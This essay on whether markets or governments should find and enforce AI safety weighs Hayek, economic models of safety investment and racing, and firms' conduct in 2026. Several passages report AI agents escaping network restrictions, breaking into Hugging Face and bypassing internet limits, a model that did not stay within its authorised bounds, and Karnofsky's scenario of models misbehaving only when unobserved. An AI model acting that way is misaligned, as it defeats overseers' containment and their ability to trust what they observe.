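# Market Forces or Government-Led Testing: How Should Safe AI Be Found?

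## The question, and the arrangements between free markets and state control

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how the world should learn to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Some would leave most of the work to competing firms, which answer to customers, courts and insurers. Others want governments to test the systems, approve them or even build them, arguing that a bad enough mistake would leave no chance to try again.

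### Discovery and decision

People in this dispute often treat two questions as one. The discovery question is who finds the methods that make AI safe, such as ways to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, to watch it while it works, and to shut it down. The decision question is who judges whether a given system is safe enough to train, use or release.

A person can consistently favour markets for discovering safety methods and government for deciding what those methods must achieve. Hadfield and Freedman hold roughly this view in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*. They want the government to set an outcome, as it does with emissions levels or accident rates, and leave the methods to others. They argue that companies have technical knowledge that regulators cannot easily obtain. But how much risk to accept in return for how much progress is a question of values, and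 a private body that answers it represents only its members.

In the opposite pairing, the government does the discovery and the developer makes the decision. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examines unreleased models and works on what its director, quoted in The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, calls "measurement science". The developer may still release the model whatever the results.

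*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three powers involved in deciding, each held by different people: the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Companies build and decide, independent evaluators can examine and warn, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. A tester can therefore establish that a system has a dangerous flaw, but the system will be stopped only if someone with the authority to stop it acts on the finding.

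AI models can also cause harm before they are released, when a rule that covers only releases would not apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got past the network restrictions around internal training and tests at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They then compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

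### Four terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, whose capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Anthropic's Mythos was one in the spring of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that it led the Trump administration to consider compulsory review before release. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that as the frontier advances, a threshold written for today's models will soon cover ordinary models from small firms, so he would attach duties to the leading companies rather than to particular models.

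A safety test is a systematic check of what a model can do or tends to do, made before or after release to judge how likely the model is to cause harm. CAISI, for example, checks whether unreleased models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers also give the testers versions with weakened safeguards, so the testers can see what a model can do without its protections.

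External harm, which economists call a negative externality, falls on people who are neither seller nor buyer, so the price does not include it. The Hugging Face intrusion is a clear example, because the company whose systems the agents entered was neither selling that model nor paying for it. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) describes the worry that some firms will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the harm.

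An irreversible catastrophe is a harm so large and lasting that nobody can correct the mistake and try again. An example would be AI systems permanently escaping all human control. The usual definition of losing control is slightly weaker. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which leaves open the possibility that people could still regain it. The Hugging Face intrusion was not an irreversible catastrophe, because people stopped it, investigated it and could change their practice afterwards.

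Nobody knows how likely the irreversible kind is. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). This is one man's guess about a loosely defined outcome, but legislators take it seriously partly because he builds the systems.

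### Seven arrangements, in order of public control

Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003), in *The New Comparative Economics*, argue that designing institutions involves a trade-off between two kinds of harm, which they call disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is the harm that private parties do to one another, such as fraud, accidents and monopoly pricing. Dictatorship is the harm that the state and its agents do, including when established firms use a regulator to keep rivals out. Djankov and colleagues rank four ways of controlling business from least to most state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. Each step reduces disorder but increases the risk of dictatorship.

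Let *x* be the loss from state power ("dictatorship") and *y* the loss from private harm ("disorder"), in the same units. The best combinations a society can reach form a downward curve, *y* = *f*(*x*), which the economists assume flattens out as *x* grows. The total loss, *x* + *f*(*x*), is then smallest where *f*′(*x*) = −1. At that point, one more unit of loss from state power prevents one unit of private harm, and any further control adds more loss than it prevents. Where customers and rivals already discipline firms well, extra state power prevents less private harm, so the best point lies nearer the market end.

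Djankov and colleagues say that only evidence about particular countries and industries can show where the best point lies. Such evidence is thin for frontier AI. An irreversible catastrophe also fits the diagram badly, since a single one would outweigh everything else on the disorder axis. The ranking is still useful, as is the reminder that a society can use several of these strategies at once.

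The four steps need to be divided more finely for AI, so this section describes seven arrangements. Two useful questions about each are who pays if a released system turns out to be unsafe and who could have stopped the release.

When only ordinary law applies, AI developers face the same rules as every other business, such as contract law, the law against fraud and the duty to take reasonable care. Hadfield and Freedman note that plaintiffs are already suing developers over chatbots that allegedly contributed to self-harm. Victims bear their own losses unless they win damages in court. In practice, only the developer can stop a release.

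Voluntary policies add company promises to ordinary law. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents setting out how they will manage the risks of more capable models, typically in the form "if a model reaches this level of capability, we will apply these safeguards". These policies give the state no new power, and victims bear losses as they would without them. The developer's executives can stop a release, or set their policy aside and go ahead. The Brookings commentary criticizes voluntary codes in general because the least careful firm sets the real level of safety and nobody can enforce the code against it.

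Under liability and insurance, legislators or judges decide who is responsible when an AI system does damage, and insurers then charge developers according to their risk. Insurers cannot price that risk until the liability rules are clear. The developer pays for damage up to the limit of its assets, or its insurer pays up to the limit of the policy. Only the developer can stop a release, but an insurer can make one expensive by refusing to cover it.

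The next step is licensed private testing, in which the government authorises competing private organisations to check developers. Ball would let developers choose whether to take part and would protect those who do from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would move some of the cost of misuse from the developer to the victims and the misusers. Testers could refuse a certificate but could not stop a developer from releasing without one. Hadfield and Freedman would have the government set the outcomes and withdraw licences from testers who fall short. They also mention the possibility of a government requiring a certificate before a developer can sell, which would make the scheme a form of approval. The two proposals are not wholly independent, since Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such testers, and Ball was a fellow there.

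In government tests without power to block, public officials test the models, but only the developer can stop a release. By May 2026 five American developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Taxpayers pay for the tests, while victims or the developer still bear the losses from any harm. The testing also depends on the developer's consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of CAISI, might not get to test the two firms' new systems. This was at least partly because of a request from the US government. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Washington had asked developers not to share unreleased models with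 the British institute, and withdrew the request in October.

Pre-release approval, or licensing, forbids a release until an authority has allowed it. A power to block is weaker, because a model may be released unless an official steps in. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft law that would create this weaker power. If officials do nothing, a model that needs approval stays unreleased, while one subject only to a blocking power can go out. The authority can stop a release, but victims and the developer bear the losses if it wrongly allows one, and the developer and everyone who would have benefited bear them if it wrongly stops one.

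Under state-controlled development, the far end of the range, a government owns, commissions or commands the building of frontier models. Taxpayers share the losses from a mistake with its victims, and only the government that built the system can stop its release. Djankov and colleagues think the case for state ownership is plausible where neither competition nor regulation can secure quality or public safety, as with prisons, the police and the army. They also point to the poor record of public enterprises.

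The list is only roughly in order. A harsh liability rule may well put more pressure on a developer than a friendly visit from government testers, even though government testing comes later in the list. At both ends of the list, the same party builds the system and assesses it. Critics of self-regulation object to this in companies, and a government that assessed its own model would be open to the same objection.

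### Where the disagreement lies

Few writers defend either a pure free market or full state control. Ball's proposal is among the most market-friendly of the serious ones. He rejects a central regulator and invokes the economist Friedrich Hayek, yet his plan depends on government authorisation, and his list of possible safeguards includes giving models to the government for national-security tests before release. Not all developers ask for a free market, either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked in September 2026 for compulsory rules that include "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Phil Aroneanu, whose group campaigns for a halt to frontier development, told the Associated Press that even the "let it rip" camp knows its position is not really tenable. Aroneanu is not neutral, but detailed proposals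 that contradict him are not easy to find.

Proposals for full state control are almost as rare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, two of them modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The most state-directed of the four is a partnership between private firms and the United States and its allies, so companies would still be involved. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would bar the release of superintelligence (AI beyond human level) and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Under this bill, the government would regulate AI but would not build models itself.

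The current disagreements are about arrangements between the two extremes. One is whether governments should only test AI systems or also have some power to approve or block them. Both sides may want the same tests, run by the same people, but they disagree about what should follow a bad result. Supporters of a public veto doubt that a developer will hold back while its rivals continue, and some of the evidence for this comes from the developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the leaders of the largest laboratories said in September 2026 that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

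Another dispute is between pre-release approval and the combination of liability with licensed private testers. It depends on whether the prospect of paying damages afterwards can replace the need for permission beforehand. For most harm it might, and Ball argues that a conventional regulator would adapt too slowly to be preferable. But liability is hard to rely on for harm that would leave nobody to sue or collect damages. Rosenbacke and colleagues support the case for approval with a more general principle, that control over an irreversible decision is real only if someone can prevent it in time. A smaller dispute, between approval and state-controlled development, is mainly among those who already doubt that a regulator could keep private builders in check.

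As of early December 2026, American federal policy still relies on voluntary government tests and a voluntary September accord with the heads of the leading firms, which provides for internal and external audits. Congress has not enacted any of the proposals for compulsory audits or shutdown powers listed in Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of their AI policy as unclear. Some states have gone ahead with their own requirements. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

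## How competition can discover safer AI

Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. If officials knew the best methods, they could require them. Because they don't, people who want to leave most safety work to competing firms argue that many firms trying different methods will find good ones sooner than a single authority could.

### Scattered knowledge and unknown methods

The argument is older than AI. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can use knowledge that no one person has. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. Much of this knowledge never gets into statistics, so a central board could not act on it. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes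 scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, dealt with facts that nobody knows yet, unlike the useful facts that the shipper and the estate agent already know. He pointed out that it would be absurd to hold a race if we knew the winner beforehand. Firms likewise compete because nobody can tell in advance which product or method will turn out best. Some of them are bound to be disappointed, which is useful because it makes them change their plans. In a 1973 essay, which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022) reproduces, Hayek added that steady improvement requires that people can try "a great many different ways of doing things".

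Applied to AI, the argument is that competition can discover which safeguards work without anyone having to know at the start. A hospital and a bank may use the same model, but the dangerous mistakes differ between them. The hospital's staff know how nurses phrase a question in a hurry, and they will notice faults that the developer never thought to test for. They can correct these faults themselves, complain or change supplier. Meanwhile, one developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests while another filters requests before they reach the model. Customers leave products that fail them, and developers copy the safeguards that help their rivals keep customers.

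Developers can copy each other's safety methods more quickly when they publish what they learn. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, a set of principles that several model providers agreed on, recommends that providers disclose lessons about safety and misuse so that others in the industry can adopt them. This is cooperation between rivals, so competition alone does not explain how good methods spread.

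Training models to follow instructions is probably the best example of a safety method that also made products more attractive to customers. After its initial training, a language model mostly continues the text it receives, so it may answer a question with another question. To make it useful, developers ask people to rate its answers and then adjust it to produce more of the kind they preferred, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use the same technique to train models to refuse to help with crimes and to stop insulting users. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that basic safety research had significant benefits for the "commercial utility" of OpenAI's systems. A developer in this position can improve safety and sales together. Competition also discourages excessive caution, because customers have little use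 for a model that refuses ordinary questions.

Hayek conceded in 1945 that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the experts. Why a model deceives its users looks much more like a scientific question than which steamers are half empty. His point about the man on the spot therefore has most force for faults that depend on how a particular customer uses a model. Hayek also thought of science as a discovery procedure, which is a reason to want many independent teams working on general methods. But scientists compete mainly for the agreement of other scientists, so this is not a reason to want profit to decide between the teams.

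Hayek also admitted that nobody can test his theory in the cases where it is interesting. If we do not know which facts competition is supposed to find, we cannot tell how many it has missed. We can check only whether societies that rely on competition find out more than others do, and he thought history showed that they did. He asked critics to compare the market with available methods, not with an ideal. For example, he compared it with a system in which only producers approved by the authorities may make a particular good, which is close to what licensing would mean for AI.

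Hayek called the cost of discovery "considerable". In most markets, discovery wastes money and some firms fail. With AI, it could also injure people who never bought the product. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) distinguishes Hayek's claim that competition uses the knowledge people already have from his claim that it creates new knowledge through innovation. A firm that uses what it knows about its own customers seldom endangers anyone else, but a firm that creates a new capability might.

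### Innovation without permission

Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) that governments should let people experiment with new technology unless someone shows that it is harmful. He calls this permissionless innovation and contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that their product is harmless.

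Thierer's main argument is that firms learn by doing, so a rule against experiments stops them from learning. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people whom a missing product would have helped. He adds that officials who write precautionary rules forbid things that would have turned out harmless and miss harms that nobody foresaw. The rules also go out of date. He cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. That figure overstates the problem because some old rules need no change, but an old rule for a technology that changes every few months probably does need updating.

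*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) makes a similar case against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The article comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours markets. Drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, it argues that a committee cannot choose safety from a list, because people have to search for it and the search is tied to progress in AI.

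Thierer would keep lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection, all of which act mostly after something has gone wrong. He makes an exception for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", for which he writes that the strictest controls are right. He puts autonomous weapons in this group and thinks some police profiling may belong there.

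Thierer's exception is broad enough to cover many of his opponents' worries. Because its criteria are joined by "or", an irreversible harm could qualify even if it were unlikely. But he requires critics to prove their case with a cost-benefit analysis, which is hard to do for a disaster that has never happened. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, he judged that the vast majority of AI applications were nothing like a weapon. That is surely still true of most applications, but people dispute whether it is true of frontier models, and his rule does not settle that dispute.

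### Releasing models in steps

Developers make a similar argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps of rising capability so that problems show while they are still small. OpenAI claimed in 2022 that releasing its models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. People often misused the models in ways other than those the company had feared most. A year later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of mental work about as well as a person. It argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt "while the stakes are relatively low". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, watching how people used its models also led the company to write more precise rules against misuse.

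The fullest statement of this argument is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), which compares two ways AI might progress. If AI jumped from toy problems to world-changing power in a single step, releasing today's weak systems would teach developers little about the powerful one, and they would have to rehearse by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. If capability instead rises gradually, working with each system prepares developers for the next. OpenAI once held the first view and now holds the second, so it regards releases as helping safety.

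In its post, OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of its old view. It had at first held back the full version of this language model in 2019 for fear of misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already iterative deployment. If he is right, developers can release models slowly and still learn from them, so the benefits of iteration are not a reason to take the next step before seeing the results of the last.

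More recent experience supports the claim that use reveals what tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that tests had not caught, and that the company paused access until it had built better tests and safeguards. This episode involved no paying customers or rivals. A single firm can learn by iteration without competition, and so could a government laboratory. Competition gives firms a reason to act on what they learn, but also a reason to hurry to the next step.

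OpenAI itself puts limits on the method. Its 2025 post acknowledged that some risks might become unacceptable, in which case the company might restrict a model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed. In September 2026 OpenAI went further, writing that it could not assume that safety work would keep pace with capability and that it would slow or stop where it could not safeguard a system. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for an organisation through which the world could slow frontier development together, which suggests that OpenAI does not trust the market to set a safe pace.

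### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out mathematically how much profit-seeking firms would spend on safety. The paper assumes that one provider owns a language model and several firms pay to use it in competing products. Its example is travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

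The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much to spend on further safety training, and finally how much to sell. The provider earns the fees and pays for running the model and for its own safety work. An agency earns money from sales and pays for production, the fee and its own safety work. It also bears the cost of accidents, in fines or lost reputation.

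Agencies and the provider both improve safety by collecting training data. Here *k* is an agency's own data and *n* is the provider's, including a small starting stock. Tsoy's formulas contain two adjustable exponents. If these are set to the simple values 1 and ½, the useful safety data behind an agency's chatbot are *N* = *k* + √*n*, and the agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*, where *a* is the cost that safety data cannot remove and *b* measures how expensive accidents are. The square root makes the provider's data count for less than the agency's own, because the agency, in effect Hayek's "man on the spot", knows its customers better.

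Let *A* be the profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, and λ the price of a unit of its safety data. One more unit of data saves the agency about *Ab*/*N*², so it buys data until this saving equals λ, at *N* = √(*Ab*/λ). If the provider's work already brings *N* to at least this level, the agency buys nothing.

Competition makes *A* larger because an agency that cuts its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. With five agencies whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas make *A* 2⅓ times as large as it would be if the agencies chose their safety spending together to maximise total profit, and each agency ends up with about 53% more useful safety data. The best formal support for the market case is that competing firms spend more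 on safety than the same firms would as a cartel.

Adding competitors can make products less safe, because each agency then sells less and has less to gain from a lower cost per sale. In the same example, going from two agencies to five reduces the useful safety data behind each product by about 17%, as long as the agencies are still buying data themselves. With enough agencies, the provider may do all the safety work, and adding more agencies then raises safety.

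The provider's safety work improves every agency's chatbot, but the provider gets back only the part of the benefit that it can win in bargaining over fees. Suppose it wins half, and the agencies pay by subscription and also buy safety data themselves. With the same exponents, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone. Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum standard for the provider can then raise both safety and the industry's profits, while a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. The model therefore supports competition among the firms that use AI and some public pressure on the firm that makes it.

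Tsoy says his model does not cover catastrophic risks. It includes harm to third parties only indirectly, to the extent that a firm is fined or loses reputation. Even his measure of market welfare, which adds customers' gains from buying to the industry's profits, leaves out the harm accidents do to customers. An appendix adds customer harm beyond what fines cover, but does not do the same for outsiders. The model would therefore count an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face only to the extent that it cost some firm in the chain money.

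A less obvious omission is the search for safer methods. The firms in the model already know that more data reliably means fewer accidents, so they only have to decide how much to buy. Hayek complained that economists tended to assume as known the facts that competition has to discover, and his complaint applies here. Tsoy shows why a firm might pay for a method that works, but not that competition would find one.

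### Safety that buyers cannot see

Both Tsoy's agencies and Hayek's customers react to failures they can notice. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes what might happen when failures can't be noticed. In his story, companies sell AI systems for customer service. The early ones give false information, insult people and offer illegal advice. The companies train them to stop, complaints become rare, and some observers celebrate because "the market takes care of it".

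Karnofsky replies that the systems have become safer only as far as anyone can tell. If developers penalise a model each time they catch it misbehaving, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. Reported incidents would fall in either case. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well. Good behaviour under human control also cannot show how a system would act if it had the chance to take control itself.

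Safety is visible when buyers can notice a failure, or hear about it, soon enough to change supplier, as when a chatbot invents a refund policy. It is hidden when the failure is very rare, comes much later, or happens only in conditions that no buyer can create beforehand. Buyers will pay extra for visible safety, but they can't tell whether a seller who claims to offer more hidden safety actually does. A firm that spends heavily on hidden safety therefore has higher costs than its rivals and may earn nothing extra in return.

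Defenders of the market can answer that some hidden faults will become easier to detect. Researchers are trying to read what goes on inside a model directly, which would reveal some of these faults, and Karnofsky himself thinks that AI might make this easier. Hospitals and banks have good reason to pay for such a check, and insurers might demand one. Wider use also reveals some hidden faults, as OpenAI found. This answer is right in principle, but somebody has to pay for the tools before buyers know that they need them. In Karnofsky's story, the research stays niche while most of the money goes into making models more capable.

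Another reply is that officials cannot see hidden faults either. If nobody can tell a safe model from one that is good at seeming safe, a government test will be fooled just as a customer would be. By Hayek's standard, missing these faults is no objection to the market if every available alternative would miss them too. I think this is the better reply, and it shows that public testing alone would not solve Karnofsky's problem. But not knowing whether a model is safe can also be a reason not to use it. A hospital that declines to buy a doubtful model protects only its own patients, because the developer can still sell the model to everyone else, whereas a government could stop the sales.

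## Why competing firms may supply too little safety

Customers push firms to fix the faults they notice, but competing firms may still spend too little on safety. An accident can hurt people who had no part in the sale, buyers may be unable to tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and a careful firm may lose the market to a faster one. Each of these failures can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

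### Who bears the loss, and who can see the risk

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $100 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. On average, it prevents $1 billion in losses, so society comes out $900 million ahead. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the loss, and outsiders the rest, the safeguard saves it an average of only $50 million, so it declines to spend the $100 million.

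The safeguard would pay for itself only if this developer bore more than 10% of the loss. If it bears only 5%, it will still buy cheap safeguards, but it will reject any that prevents less than $20 of expected harm per dollar spent. External harm is therefore a reason to expect firms to supply some safety, but too little.

A firm's share of the loss can grow if an accident frightens its customers away. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow AI adoption, which gives the whole industry a commercial reason to avoid them. But people who lose trust in AI as a whole will also leave the careful firms, so the careless firm bears only part of that loss too.

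If customers would instead bear 10% of the loss and outsiders 85%, the safeguard is worth $100 million to customers and $50 million to the developer, which together is more than it costs. If customers could check that the product had the safeguard, they could pay $75 million extra and both sides would gain. If they can't check, they can't tell the safeguard from a rival's empty promise, so they pay nothing extra and the developer again leaves it out, and both customers and the developer miss out on that gain.

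Even a developer that would bear the whole loss, and whose customers could inspect everything, might skip the safeguard. Suppose it takes three months to install, and a rival would use those months to win customers worth $2 billion in profit. Installing the safeguard would save the developer $1 billion in expected losses but lose it $2 billion in profit. Most of that profit would go to the rival, so the delay would cost society much less than it cost the developer.

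These failures often occur together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the airliner's limitations, and people died as a result. The buyers were airlines, which know far more about aircraft than most companies know about AI. But American regulators had certified the plane, so the case is evidence against careless public approval as well as against competition.

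### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how far the pressure to hurry might go by modelling *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more caution always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

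A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so the teams choose *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

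With μ and enmity (*e*) both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses ⅕, and the chance rises to 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so its own caution is less likely to matter, while a small cut in safety improves its chances of winning as much as before. Lower enmity leads teams to choose more safety, and if *e* falls to ½, two teams choose complete safety.

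Better knowledge of rivals' progress can also make the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how careful it can be. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, and it will do so if the leader is too cautious. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/*e*. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of up to 0.3, and a near tie allows almost no safety. For two teams with μ and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

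The chance of disaster is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then cut safety to make up for their weakness. Adding rivals usually increases the danger, but in this case it can reduce it. If capability matters much more than caution, say with μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

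These percentages follow from invented inputs and are not forecasts. The result depends most on the assumption that the winner takes everything. AI firms have so far competed through a series of releases, and a firm that falls behind can still sell its model and regain the lead within months. The next most important assumption is that caution always slows a firm down. Training models on human feedback made them both safer and easier to sell, and competition would lead firms to adopt a method like that sooner. The result also depends on some enmity between teams, since teams that do not know their capabilities and do not mind who wins choose complete safety.

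Armstrong and colleagues leave out customers, courts, the search for safer methods, and people outside the race. In their model, a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for the other teams, so the danger comes entirely from racing. A racing firm would have even less reason for caution if most of the damage fell on other people.

Hayek valued competition partly because it spreads knowledge of what works. Armstrong and colleagues' result doesn't contradict him, because it concerns knowledge of who is ahead. A rule that makes firms publish their safety methods helps them discover what works, while a public ranking of whose next model is nearest completion might only make everyone hurry.

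### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm within five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

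One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Assuming governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave it an average severity rating of 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest. On average they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. In a second scenario, with practical measures against the risks, that chance fell to between 5% and 10%, while five other risks stayed above 10%. The experts apparently thought that policy could substantially reduce the danger from racing.

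Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. A panel cannot observe how often races end in catastrophe, and a rating of rivalry between "developers or states" is only partly about markets. The study's evidence on who bears the harm is more relevant to the invented example. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers, governments and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives.

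Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though their international report makes no policy recommendations. They also found firms doing more than would be expected if firms simply ignored harm to third parties. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, most of whose victims would be neither buyers nor sellers of the models.

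### How firms behaved in 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, because in their model a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

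A reasonable defence of the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one. The promise also mattered most in a close race, which is when the new policy allows Anthropic to continue. Amodei has since written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

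The best evidence in the firms' favour is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026. No federal rule required the restriction, and the release came three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. This is his own estimate, but a firm that cared only about being first would be unlikely to wait.

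More restraint followed in the summer. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

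In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI responded by stopping other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with outside tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

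A supporter of markets can point out that no authority ordered any of these steps. The firms gave up time and sales while competing with each other. OpenAI itself found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra and withheld the product before it could harm any customer. A critic can reply that the summer pauses followed incidents, which is late if the next incident might be much worse. Each firm also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

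Political pressure makes it even harder to tell why firms paused. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). This came after OpenAI's August pause but before the wider one, though the company may have expected trouble from Congress earlier. If firms hold back because they fear new laws, their restraint is partly due to the government even when the government does nothing, and it could fade with the threat. However, Homeland Security News Wire notes that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

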